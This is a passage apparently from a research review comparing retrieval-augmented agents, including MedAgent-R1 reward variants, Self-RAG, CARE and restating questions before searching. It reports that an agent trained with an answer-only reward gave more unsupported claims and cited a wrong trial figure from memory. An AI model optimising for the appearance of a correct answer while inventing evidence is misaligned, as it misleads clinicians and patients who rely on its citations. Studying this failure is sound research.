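| Model | Accuracy (%) | Unsupported claims (%) | Match with physicians' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary RAG | 59.4 | 17.7 | 62.5 |
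| Self-RAG, retrained on Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3 | 12.5 | 70.2 |
| MedAgent-R1, fine-tuning only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| MedAgent-R1, answer reward only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| MedAgent-R1, full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o as a search agent | 84.3 | 8.8 | 79.2 |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by five points but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. The full reward kept the accuracy and removed most of those claims. A 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. The comparison with Self-RAG is less informative because that model had no medical training.

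The measure counts any claim without a citation as unsupported, even if it is true, and the reward trains the agent to cite everything. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting. The match with the physicians' list is harder to explain by formatting. Two physicians who checked 300 claims also found a large gap between the two versions.

One case involves a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The version trained only on answers recommended a suitable pair of drugs, but wrote that one of them had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. It had not looked up the trial, which found a 14% reduction. The 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The version trained with the full reward found the trial report and cited the figure correctly.

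Removing the condition on the answer's credit while keeping $f$ in the reward left 12.8% of claims without support. Removing both left 28.5% without support. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the full version in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference. Removing $v$ lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing the penalty for extra searches changed little.

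The researchers also replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell to 58.5% for the full version but only to 69.4% for the version trained on answers alone, which suggests that the answer-only version mostly answered from memory. The exact size of each drop is uncertain because the starting scores appear to come from the complete tests rather than the 800 questions used here. Still, relying on evidence clearly has a drawback, since the full version, the more faithful of the two, did worse when its search results were useless.

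### When to search and when to restate

A query needs retrieval if it lacks sufficient context in Joren and colleagues' sense. Kylar's problem has sufficient context, and for such problems a search could even do harm. For example, a search on the puzzle about infertile rabbits might well return the Fibonacci solution.

Questions about recent events need retrieval, because restating a question cannot supply facts the model lacks. Without retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question. With passages from web pages chosen in advance, it answered about 78% correctly, an estimate based on its scores with sufficient and insufficient passages. If the missing fact is private or invented, like a price deleted from a word problem, neither restatement nor retrieval can recover it, and the model has to ask for it.

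The methods complement each other when a question sets several conditions and needs outside facts. Listing the conditions before searching could keep the search query focused on the question, and restating the relevant facts afterwards, as Jin and colleagues train models to do, could help the model use what it found. Liang and colleagues' auditing method includes a similar check, which splits the question into constraints and looks for the first point where the agent committed to something without verifying a constraint. When Kimi K2.6 resumed its failed searches with the resulting advice, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 34.0% to 45.1%. However, the auditor was told which searches had failed, and the method combines this check with two others.

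Searching the web and quoting from the supplied text are alternatives only when the user has already supplied text that contains the answer. Wang and colleagues made the closest available comparison, testing CARE, which quotes from the supplied text, against models trained to search the web. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, CARE's average F1 on long texts was 56.8, compared with 49.2 and 47.5 for two search models. On CofCA, whose passages contradict real facts as ConFiQA's do, the search models scored 43.6 and 47.3, below the original model's 58.4, while CARE scored 64.6. Web searches tend to return the real fact instead of the altered one in the passage.

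Both tests favour CARE because the supplied text always contains the answer. The models also differed in their training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CARE would need to be combined with retrieval to use facts outside the text.

No published study appears to compare retrieval with a method like SIFT on the same questions. The usual benchmarks don't suit this comparison, because GSM8K problems include every fact needed to solve them and FreshQA questions contain few conditions to misread. A useful test would try each method alone and then both together, on questions that state several conditions but omit a public fact needed for the answer.
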